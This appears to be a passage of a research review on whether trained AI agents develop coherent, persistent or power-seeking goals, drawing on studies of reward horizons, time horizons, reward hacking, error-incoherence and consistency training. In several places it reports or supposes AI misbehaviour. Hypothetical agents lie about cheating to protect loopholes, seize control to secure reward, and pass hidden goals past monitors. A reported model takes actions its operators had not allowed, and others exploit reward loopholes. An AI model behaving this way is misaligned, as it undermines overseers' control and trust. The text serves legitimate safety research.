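Suppose a developer rewards the agent each evening with the shop's profit for that day. On day 10 the agent can buy a $30 advertisement that will bring in $50 on day 15. If γ is 0.99, the advertisement adds −30 + 0.99⁵ × 50, or about $17.50, to the return, so training encourages it. If γ is 0.9, it adds −30 + 0.9⁵ × 50, or about −$0.50, so training slightly discourages it. Both rollouts last 30 days, but with the lower γ the agent learns to look less than five days ahead. If the developer instead gives a single reward at the end, which Redwood Research describes as standard for language models, every action in the rollout shares the same result.

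An agent that cares only about the current episode may also be easier to catch. In the tests described earlier, it should accept a tempting offer of reward even if it knows that developers will then decline to release it. But such a test works only if the agent believes the offer, and training against agents that accept might teach later agents to distrust such offers.

Shah's argument weakens as agents get faster. An agent might do in an hour what takes a person a day, so a month-long rollout could contain years of human work. Redwood Research similarly stresses how long the agent thinks its episode is. If the agent treats a whole deployment as one episode, seizing control could be a practical way to secure its reward. Shah doesn't rule out longer-term goals. He says deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, but he sees no argument that it will by default.

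### How short-term motives could become long-term ones

A model could have a reason to care about future rollouts if it sees all its copies as one individual. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode* points out that human writing usually refers to an AI by the name of the model, as if this were so. A model that adopts this view before reinforcement learning begins might seek reward for every copy that shares its weights, including those in future rollouts.

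Training removes a model's concern for future copies of itself only if that concern lowers its reward. For example, developers might ask a model after each task whether it cheated, and reward the answer separately for honesty. A model that cares only about its current score would confess, but one that also cares about future copies might lie so that the developers don't fix the loophole, which would lower its score. If rollouts never affect one another, the two models earn the same reward and training doesn't favor either. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode* suggests that current training has few such interactions, but that they will become more common as developers train agents to work together.

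Because the two motives are similar, a model can also easily move from one to the other. It can keep pursuing reward and change only its idea of whose reward counts. This could help training narrow the motive, but it could also let the motive widen again after release. If near-term models do seek reward, the same analysis tentatively gives a 55% chance that they will care only about the current episode, a 20% chance that they will look further ahead without protecting this motive from training, and a 25% chance that they will look further ahead and protect it.

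Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how a short-term motive could change during deployment. An agent that has learned to seek reward may discover that training has ended and no reward will come. It might then act as though training could still be going on, fall back on its other motives, or reflect on what to pursue, with unpredictable results. If one copy settles on an ambitious goal, it has a reason to pass that goal to other copies through shared notes or code, whereas a copy that only wants a high score today has no reason to spread or defend its motive.

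An ambitious goal might need to arise in only one copy of a model to spread to others. If such a goal arises in one rollout per million and a company runs ten million, about ten copies would have it, even though a thousand test rollouts would almost certainly have missed it. For the goal to spread, one of those copies would have to send a message that other copies read and act on, and monitors would have to miss it. As an example of a trait that did spread, Redwood Research cites the period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X. But repeating a name in public posts is much easier than adopting a hidden long-term plan, and Redwood Research calls its own analysis inherently speculative.

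### The argument that long training favours power

*Power seeking agents will likely be developed* predicts a more direct effect of long training. When a language model learns to predict text, training treats the earlier words as fixed, so it never rewards the model for choosing a word to make later text easier to predict. Reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything it leads to before the score arrives. If paying a supplier early on day 3 secures scarce stock on day 20, training can reward the payment.

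Money, access and influence help with many aims, so an agent that learns to choose actions for their consequences should often find it useful to gain them. On this argument, how strongly training pushes an agent to seek them depends on how much of the training is reinforcement learning, how long the tasks are, and how much general problem-solving they require. Long tasks of one narrow kind might teach only a strategy that is useful for that kind of task.

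Learning to imitate people may weaken this tendency. That training comes first, seems to shape the model strongly, and rarely conflicts with solving problems, since a decent person can be as good at mathematics as anyone else. *Power seeking agents will likely be developed* predicts that developers will keep training until this protection fails, because agents that pursue results are useful and any company that doesn't build them could fall behind.

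The suggested early signs include avoiding distractions and obtaining the access a task needs before starting it. These fit goal persistence just as well. A shop agent that asks for the supplier's password on day 1 needs it to do its job. Repeatedly collecting passwords its task didn't require, or keeping passwords after the month ended, would suggest something more. Shah likewise notes that most such subgoals are sensible whether an AI's final goals are good or bad.

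### Measurements of task length

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defined a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In early 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes. The horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and growth may have sped up in 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was still fast in November 2026 and that the models' abilities are getting harder to measure.

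The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

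Longer horizons are a sign of greater goal persistence, because agents could not complete long tasks if they kept losing track of them. But they are also a sign of greater skill, and METR's measure doesn't separate the two. If a model is equally likely to fail at any point, a 50-minute horizon means a 56% chance of failing for each hour the task would take a human, while a 10-hour horizon would mean a 7% chance. The model could achieve that improvement by making fewer programming mistakes or by losing track of the task less often.

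Better scaffolds, the software around the model, might also explain some of the growth. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, found no controlled comparison of the model's contribution with the scaffold's. An agent whose scaffold makes it reread its instructions every hour may complete longer tasks even if the underlying model is no more persistent.

### A model that kept trying

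OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides more direct evidence of persistence. It describes an internal model that was designed to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When a restriction blocked this model, it often kept trying instead of stopping and returning to the user as earlier models had, and this sometimes led it to take actions its operators had not allowed. OpenAI paused its staff's access while it improved the model and added a monitor that reviews whole rollouts, then restored limited access.

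The company also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts. When it trained the new model to remember them, the model stayed aligned with what users wanted for longer. An agent can therefore keep pursuing a target after forgetting the limits on how to reach it. For example, a shop agent could still be working hard for a high balance on day 25 after forgetting its owner's instruction never to sell below cost.

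A score for the final result might easily reward profit and neglect the owner's rules. For example, if the owner forbids selling below cost but doing so wins customers and raises the balance, an agent earns a higher score by breaking the rule unless the scoring includes it. OpenAI's experience suggests that developers can correct this by directly training agents to follow rules.

OpenAI describes the model as taking unwanted actions in pursuit of the user's goal. This fits goal persistence, but it isn't evidence that the model was pursuing an aim of its own across unrelated tasks. The new model also differed from earlier ones in ways other than its training on long tasks, so we can't tell from its behaviour how much of the persistence came from that training.

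### Changing only the length of training examples

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of length. The researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate a stronger model's completed rollouts on command-line tasks. The copies learned from the same set of rollouts, but each saw them only up to a certain length. Each copy then made eight attempts at every task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark.

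| Length kept, in tokens | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Successes after recovering from a failure | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 78 | 24 | 61 | 10 |
| 8,192 | 97 | 25 | 72 | 22 |
| 12,288 | 111 | 29 | 82 | 35 |
| 16,384 | 110 | 26 | 83 | 51 |

Copies trained only on the beginnings of rollouts tended to stop too early. Copies also trained on later steps learned to recover from failures, which is the behaviour Soares expects long tasks to reward. But training on the longest examples brought almost no further recoveries and made the agents less efficient, with successful attempts averaging 12.7 steps, compared with 10.8 for the copy trained on 12,288 tokens. Dang and colleagues interpret this as over-persistence, meaning the agent keeps acting when it no longer needs to.

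An agent that keeps working when it doesn't need to has learned a habit of continuing, and may not be checking whether its actions still serve the task. Soares's argument applies only if the agent steers toward a target, and we can't tell from the number of steps whether an agent is doing that or continuing out of habit.

The content of the later examples also mattered. In another version, Dang and colleagues trained a copy of the model first on short openings, then only on the longer continuations to which it already assigned the highest probability. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, this raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126. So a developer can get more useful persistence without lengthening the examples further.

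The experiment has two limits as a test of Soares's argument. Longer examples contain more text, so the copies also differed in how much training they received. The copies also learned by imitation, with no reward for finishing a task. No published experiment seems to vary the length of reinforcement learning tasks while holding everything else fixed. Such an experiment could train two copies of a model equally, one on day-long shop tasks and the other on month-long ones, and then test both on unrelated work.

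### Evidence for reward-seeking and wider effects

Reinforcement learning can teach models to exploit flaws in a task even when nobody tells them to. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, such as a flawed measure of success or a way to tamper with the reward. The trained models often learned to use the loopholes, but a model could learn to do this without ever thinking about reward. Redwood Research similarly doesn't count a fixed habit of cheating on faulty tests as fitness-seeking.

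More reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model express more interest in power. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan (2026) tested versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think saved at different points in its training. The tests used InstrumentalEval, a benchmark for behaviour such as self-preservation, gathering resources, deception and resisting oversight. The rate of such behaviour was 25.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose to 46.1% about 200 steps into reinforcement learning, and fell to 11.8% by the end. In preliminary results for a larger, 32-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end of reinforcement learning.

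These results are evidence against a simple rule that any reinforcement learning makes models seek power. They provide less evidence about long tasks, because the saved versions differed in amount of training, not in task length. Alparslan also cautions that the judges who scored the answers agreed only moderately, so the size of each rate is uncertain. A developer who tested the model only at the beginning and end of training would have missed the early peak.

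Training on a narrow task can change a model's choices on other tasks. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to earn as much as it could in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or gain by betraying the other. The model learned to betray a cooperative opponent. On unrelated tasks, including one where it decided how much money to share, it was then consistently more selfish than before the training.

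Of these results, this one comes closest to showing a goal that holds across contexts, since a reward in one setting changed what the model chose in others. The model might now value its own payoff more, or it might only have learned to act selfishly when a task resembles an economic game. To distinguish these, researchers could give the model work with no payoffs to divide, such as fixing code, and see whether it tries to gain anything for itself.

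## Reasoning before answering

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to the right result. The evidence on how this affects coherence seems mixed. Models' choices fit the axioms of expected utility theory better when the models can reason first. But the longer a model reasons, the more its mistakes tend to vary from one run to the next.

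### Testing the four axioms

*Sparks of Rationality* tests each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms with its own kind of question. The model usually has to answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

| Axiom | Example of the options | What counted as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, shown in both orders | Declining to compare the options, or changing the answer when the order changed |
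| Transitivity | Pairs drawn from three acts: a lie that saves a life, a truth that costs one, and a silence that costs one | A cycle |
| Continuity | A sure $20, or a gamble between $30 and $10, with the chance of $30 rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points | Switching between the gamble and the sure sum more than once |
| Independence | Two lotteries, before and after mixing each with the same third lottery | Reversing the choice after the mixing |

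Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately, across several model families and sizes. This is stronger evidence about a model's own preferences for some axioms than for others.

The continuity and independence questions told the model that its goal should be to maximise its monetary gain, because the researchers needed to know which option it would rank higher before they could build the mixtures. In one question, option A gave a 67% chance of $30 and option B a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The average payoffs are $23.40 and $16.70, so a model can pass by working out two averages and picking the larger, whether or not it has any preference for money of its own. The test therefore measured how consistently the model applied a goal given in the prompt.

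The completeness test mainly checks whether the model gives the same answer when the options change order, so it is closer to a test of invariance. A model with one of Thornley's preferential gaps could pass by always naming the same option. The transitivity questions are better evidence of axiom coherence, because many of them left the model to decide what mattered.

Reasoning may also lead a model to adopt a goal that nobody gave it. In a later experiment, Qwen3-4B chose between sure sums and gambles without being given an objective. With reasoning on, it switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble once the gamble's average payoff was larger. Training on math problems might encourage this, because it rewards treating questions that contain numbers as calculations. The habit had limits, since the model strongly preferred a bet with known 50% odds to a comparable bet with unknown odds,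 and it rejected almost every gamble when a prompt told it to act afraid.

The written reasoning does not always determine the answer, either. When the researchers offered Qwen3-8B a choice between $20 and $30, it reasoned at length that an AI cannot receive money, concluded that it should say "Indifferent", and then answered "B".

### Better versions of the same outcome

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested models' preferences without telling the models what to value. They took 100 of the outcomes Mazeika and colleagues had used and had an AI model write seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. One set might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. Each tested model then compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair.

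A model that picks a decent generator over a holiday half the time should pick an excellent generator over the same holiday at least as often. For each rival outcome, Ajayi and colleagues counted a set of seven versions as consistent if their share of wins never fell as the versions improved. They also tested whether the share of wins showed a clear trend across the versions.

| Model | Wins never fell, reasoning off | Wins never fell, reasoning on | Clear trend, reasoning off | Clear trend, reasoning on |
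|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning helped the three GPT-5.4 models a great deal and two others slightly, but it made GLM-4.5 worse. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time on average, so not knowing the right order can't explain the failures.

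The test is strict in that a single changed answer out of 20 can make a set fail, but a flat line still passes. A model that turns down the generator every time, however good it is, passes because it never shows a fall. That could be a reasonable preference for holidays, but it tells us little about whether the model responds to quality. Reasoning made clear trends less common in all six models, so part of the apparent gain may come from models consistently choosing one side of a comparison.

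The benefit of reasoning also varied by subject. For outcomes about life and species, the average share of consistent results was 68% among models without reasoning and 89% among models with it. For personal freedom, the shares were nearly equal, at 38% and 39%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out an ordering a model already has rather than creating one. This is plausible but rests on little data, since only four sets of outcomes concerned life and species and only three concerned personal freedom.

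### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Those experiments switched reasoning on and off in finished models, so they don't show what training does to it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used reinforcement learning to make a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, better at forecasting. Most of the training consisted of about 52,000 questions drawn from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. The model gave one answer and a probability q that the answer was right. Its reward was

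reward = 2 − (1 − q)² if the answer was right, and −q² if it was wrong.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the average reward is p + 2pq − q², which is highest when q equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average reward of 1.19, while stating 100% gives 1.10. The reward for each forecast doesn't depend on the model's other forecasts.

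The model nevertheless became somewhat more consistent. Chandak and colleagues applied ten checks from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) to its forecasts of events up to 2028. One score measures how much guaranteed profit a bettor could make from inconsistencies in the forecasts (a Dutch book). Its average fell from 0.031 to 0.026, or about 15%. (Chandak and colleagues give 44% in their main text, but 15% in their detailed results.) The score fell by 75% on a check of the probability that two events will both happen. The model got worse on a check that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening add up to 1, where the score rose by 46%.

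A reward for accuracy can reduce inconsistency because inconsistent forecasts are less accurate than they could be. The earlier agent gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. If the penalty for each forecast is its squared error, the agent's total penalty is 0.41 when it rains and 0.61 when it doesn't. Forecasts of 0.55 and 0.45 would lower these totals to 0.405 and 0.605. But that reduces the penalty by only 0.005, and learning more about the weather could easily reduce it far more. A pressure this weak might well produce uneven results. The training also included only about 2,000 yes-or-no questions, the kind most similar to the check on which the model got worse.

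Correcting forecasts directly has a narrower effect. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* reports that adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy one check made them more consistent on that check, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

### Measuring whether mistakes repeat

The research that seems to point the other way began in 2023 with an informal survey by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who suspected that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. Five scientists ranked 60 AI models, organisms, people and organisations by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent.

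The coherence rankings differed widely from person to person, perhaps because the question described coherence in several ways, including how well a single fixed utility function explained an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein also noted that people may see a clever agent's actions as incoherent because they don't understand them.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with a measurement. They had models attempt the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

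error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how much single runs differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error,

where the totals cover all the questions in a set. A model that makes the same mistakes every time scores 0. A score of 1 means that its average result is right and all its error comes from variation between runs.

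On coding tasks, the researchers recorded which tests a model's program passed in each run. If there is one test and the program passes it in 80% of runs, the error is 0.2, the squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04, and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2 = 80%. With a single test, the measure always equals the pass rate. With more tests, it also depends on how the failures are spread. If a program always passes one of two tests and always fails the other, the error is 0.5 and none of it is variance. If it instead passes each test half the time, half of that same error is variance.

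The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and questions about matters such as whether they would accept being shut down. They also repaired real software (SWE-bench). The researchers ran each question at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the same split based on answer probabilities, and other versions gave similar results. On the science and general knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the measured variance comes from the models' sensitivity to those examples rather than from chance.

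### Longer reasoning, harder questions and larger models

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them and found that error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on every kind of task. Models generally reason for longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs with longer reasoning than that question's median had much higher error-incoherence than shorter runs but about the same accuracy. Coding runs with more actions than usual showed the same pattern.

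This does not establish that long reasoning causes the variation, because a run may become long when the model is uncertain and keeps revising its answer. When the researchers increased the amount of reasoning the models could do, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be a sign that the model is having difficulty with the task.

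Answers about shutdown could vary too. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers in almost every run. The researchers picked this example because its variance was among the highest, so it isn't typical. But the switching is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model has a firm attitude to shutdown and reports it openly.

Larger models made fewer errors, but the effect of size on error-incoherence depended on question difficulty. In the Qwen3 family, which went up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with model size on the easiest general knowledge questions. On the hardest, it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Bias and variance both shrank with size, but on hard questions variance shrank more slowly than bias. The Gemma 3 family behaved similarly, while Llama 3 showed no such rise on the hardest general knowledge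 questions.

Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing bias. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, the variance was inversely proportional to group size. If the variance is 0.16 and the squared bias is 0.04, averaging 16 answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 80% to 20%. A shop agent could average several demand forecasts, but it can't average actions such as issuing refunds.

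### A model trained to imitate an optimiser

The researchers also built a simple setting in which they knew the right target exactly. They wrote an ordinary program that moves a point toward the lowest part of a bowl-shaped surface in steps of fixed length, and recorded 20,000 of its paths, each 4,096 steps long. They then trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next step from the current position. The transformers had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters.

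Each trained network then took 2,048 steps from thousands of starting points, using its own predictions. The larger networks finished closer to the bottom. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

If language models trained to pursue goals behaved the same way, a capable model would be more likely to act erratically than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But these networks were trained only to imitate single steps, and were not rewarded for reaching the bottom of the bowl. Small errors could accumulate because training never showed the networks how to recover from their own mistakes, whereas reinforcement learning on long tasks can reward recovery. Critics also object that the smaller networks' bias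 came from lack of skill, since a network that stalls halfway down the bowl isn't pursuing some other goal.

### The critics and the researchers' position

The main criticism concerns what a high score means. Error-incoherence describes the make-up of a model's errors and ignores how large they are. Two models illustrate the difference:

| | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
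| Model A | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 30% |
| Model B | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 80% |

Model B is more accurate, and its results vary less from run to run. Anyone choosing a model to run a shop would prefer it, and most people would call it more coherent. It scores worse only because its bias has shrunk even more than its variance. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores a perfect 0.

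Variation can also be deliberate. An agent that bargains with the same suppliers every week might vary its opening offers to stay unpredictable. A measure that treats every difference between runs as variance would count this against the agent if the offers led to different results.

Hägele and colleagues reply that they meant to separate the type of error from its frequency. They expect total error to keep falling as models improve, and they want to know what the remaining failures will look like. They see the results as some evidence that future failures will resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They still worry about badly chosen training goals, which would produce bias. They also accept that their method needs tasks with a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended or hidden goals. After the criticism,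 they revised their wording to make clear that the measure covers only errors, not how consistent a model's successes are.

One of the researchers added that Model B's profile would be reassuring, because any unintended goal would probably differ between runs and over time. That inference is less certain than the measurements, because a model with a stable hidden aim would show no bias on a test where pursuing that aim leads to the right answer.

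A reward for correct results penalises consistent and occasional mistakes in proportion to how often each occurs. It therefore pushes total error down without directly favouring either kind of remaining error.

### Why the results can both be true

The experiments on axioms and on mistakes measure different kinds of consistency. *Sparks of Rationality* and Ajayi and colleagues tested whether a model's answers to related questions fit together, with the random sampling that chatbots normally use turned off. Hägele and colleagues kept the sampling and tested whether repeated attempts at one question agreed. A model could rank suppliers without a cycle in every run and still rank them differently from one run to the next.

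The experiments also differ in whether researchers controlled the amount of reasoning. When they allowed a model to reason, or to reason for longer, its answers usually became somewhat more consistent by either standard. The large increases in error-incoherence appeared when they compared runs whose length had varied without their intervention.

Reasoning therefore most clearly improves axiom coherence and, judging by order effects, invariance. It helps most when the question has a calculable answer or the prompt supplies a goal. The forecasting result concerns the consistency of beliefs, which an agent needs to maximise expected utility but which does not determine its preferences.

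Error-incoherence is a poor guide to goal persistence. Suppose a shop agent aims at profit in half of its month-long rollouts and at good reviews in the other half. Its final balances would vary greatly, even if it kept the same goal throughout each rollout. Another agent might lose track of its task on day 10 of every rollout and always finish with the same low balance, which would give it an error-incoherence of 0 even though its goal never persisted.

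None of these experiments looked for a cross-context goal.

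## Training models to be consistent with themselves

Developers can train a model directly for consistency by comparing several of its outputs and training it until they agree, even when an inconsistency wouldn't lower its score on a task. Researchers call this consistency training. It usually doesn't need anyone to supply the right answers, so it is easy to run on a large scale. The kind of coherence it can produce depends on which outputs developers compare.

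### Ignoring an irrelevant cue

A user who writes "I think the answer is B" can often get a model to argue for B. Researchers call this tendency to agree with a user's mistaken view sycophancy. It is a failure of invariance, because the user's guess doesn't change the right answer. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, train against it in three steps:

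1. Ask the model a question without a cue, and save its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue, such as a user's suggestion of a randomly chosen answer.
3. Fine-tune the model to write the saved reasoning and answer when it sees the question with the cue.

Nobody checks whether the saved answer is right. The suggestion is random and therefore sometimes correct, so the model learns to ignore it rather than to avoid the suggested answer.

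Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on one kind of cue, then tested it on new sets of questions with that cue and eight others. For most cues, the table shows how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and option order, the table shows how often the model changed its answer. They trained the control model on its own answers to questions without cues.

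| Cue | Before training | Control | After consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| A black square marks the right answer in earlier examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

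Training on one cue made the model less sensitive to most of the others, but barely changed its sensitivity to the order of options. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because changing the order adds no text for the model to ignore. A shop agent that buys from whichever supplier's email it reads first might therefore keep doing so, even after learning to ignore customers' suggestions.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used the same method on newer models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. After training, Gemma 3 27B resisted a wrong suggestion on 79.5% of questions, up from 67.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on 89.2%, up from 86.0%. They also trained the models so that their internal activity on a prompt containing the suggestion matched their activity on the same prompt without it. This worked about as well on Gemma (80.1%) but barely changed Gemini (86.7%).

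They also trained the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play. In one test, training on outputs cut the share of disguised harmful requests that Gemini answered from 67.8% to 2.9%. But it also cut the share of harmless requests that Gemini answered, from 98.1% to 73.1%, in a test where those requests looked harmful. In every training example, the model had refused the plain request, so it may have learned to refuse more often as well as to ignore the disguise.

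### Matching what a model says to what it does

A model can also describe its own behaviour wrongly. For example, the shop agent might say that it refunds every damaged item, then refuse to refund one. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to remove such mismatches. The model writes several descriptions of how it handles a certain kind of request and, separately, several responses to one such request. The training rewards each description for how well it predicts the model's most likely response, and each response for how well it fits the model's most likely description. Developers can use either reward or both.

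Pres and colleagues taught a model to produce flips of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads, but told it the chances for only 50 of them. They then rewarded it for stating chances that fitted its own flips of 40 others. This consistency training also made its stated chances for the last ten coins, which they had left out of the training, match its flips more closely. The R² of the match rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 would be perfect.

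In another experiment, changing the model's descriptions of its own behavior improved an outside model's predictions of when it would refuse a request from 36% to 92%. Changing its responses instead reduced its failure rate on a test of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%. Training could therefore make the shop agent consistent either by making it pay the refund it promised or by making it admit that it refuses some refunds.

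### Rewarding the majority answer

Developers can also reward a model for agreeing with itself on a single question. In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer, which requires no training. A developer can turn this into a training method by treating the most common answer as correct. Each sampled answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes the matching answers more likely.

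Suppose the shop agent calculates the number of lamps in a shipment ten times. It gets 144 six times and 156 four times, and the right number is 156. The average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. By the earlier formula, each wrong answer has an advantage of +0.82 and each right one has −1.22, so training makes the mistake more likely.

Majority rewards can still raise accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on 70 questions and 40% of the time on 30 others, and each question has only one tempting wrong answer. Its accuracy is 54%. If training makes it always give its original majority answer, its accuracy rises to 70%. Its error-incoherence falls to 0 because it gets the other 30 questions wrong every time.

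Majority rewards can also strengthen a cycle of preferences, making the model easier to exploit even though it answers each question more consistently. In Goldstein's example, the model made each choice in the cycle 60% of the time. A majority reward compares only answers to the same question, so it pushes each of these probabilities toward 100%. A trader who offered each of the three swaps once would then get all three accepted nearly every time, up from about 22%.

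In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) prove a more general result about methods that sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Selecting by score makes bad answers rarer if higher-scoring answers are less likely to be bad, but more common if they are more likely to be bad, and in that case sampling more candidates doesn't help. Africa and Mani list Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 among the models whose developers have already used related methods, sampling several answers and training on selected ones.

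### Penalties built from decision theory

Training can discourage a preference cycle only by comparing answers to different questions. The economist Isaiah Andrews proposes a way to do this in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). Some theorems in decision theory give the exact conditions under which a set of choices fits some utility function. A developer could generate artificial choices, check whether a model's answers meet those conditions and penalise any violation, without having to decide what the model should prefer.

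One of Andrews's tests uses budgets. Suppose the shop agent has $10 to spend on cases and lamps:

- When cases cost $1 and lamps cost $2, it buys 2 cases and 4 lamps.
- When cases cost $2 and lamps cost $1, it buys 4 cases and 2 lamps.

Each purchase costs $10. At the first prices, the second bundle would have cost 4 × $1 + 2 × $2 = $8, so the agent could have bought it and had $2 left. It chose the first bundle anyway, which shows that it prefers the first. At the second prices, the first bundle would also have cost $8, so choosing the second bundle shows the opposite preference. No utility function that rises with the amount of each product fits both choices.

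The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases fits such a utility function exactly when it contains no contradiction like this, either directly or through a longer chain of purchases. Afriat also proposed an efficiency index to measure how serious a contradiction is. An alternative counts as affordable only if it costs no more than a given share of the budget, and the index is the largest share at which the contradiction disappears. Here the alternative costs $8 out of a $10 budget. The contradiction remains at any share above 80% and disappears below that, so the index is 0.8. Andrews proposes a penalty of 1 minus the index, or 0.2 here.

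The index is useful for training because it changes gradually as the purchases change:

| Cases and lamps bought at the first prices | Cases and lamps bought at the second prices | Cost of the alternative | Index | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 4 and 2 | $8.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 and 3.5 | 3.5 and 3 | $9.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 4 and 3 | 3 and 4 | $11.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

A pass-or-fail test would score the first two rows the same, but the index lets training favour the rollout that came closest to being consistent.

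The index can miss a contradiction when an alternative costs exactly as much as the agent spent. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random avoids this problem, as long as the agent always spends its whole budget. Models might also be so consistent on simple tests that training has little to correct. In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to spend on two goods, and the model's average index was above 0.997. Andrews expects the penalty to matter more with many goods and budgets.

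This penalty would leave the model's utility function unspecified, whereas Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuning installed a chosen attitude to risk. Andrews also recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and checking consistency only within that role. That would reward axiom coherence in each role, but the model could still have different preferences as a shopkeeper and as an investor, so it would be under no direct pressure to develop a cross-context goal.

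Andrews only proposes these penalties, but Dragonevskiy has trained models with a similar one for beliefs. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), Dragonevskiy penalises a model by the guaranteed profit of a bettor who exploits its stated probabilities, the quantity that de Finetti's theorem says is zero for consistent beliefs. Each training step compares probabilities in two ways:

- **A statement and its negation:** the bettor profits if the two probabilities don't add up to 100%, as in the earlier rain example.
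- **The same statement in two formats:** if the model gives it 80% in a Russian yes-or-no question and 60% in an English true-or-false question, the profit is |0.80 − 0.60| / 2 = 0.10 for each dollar staked.

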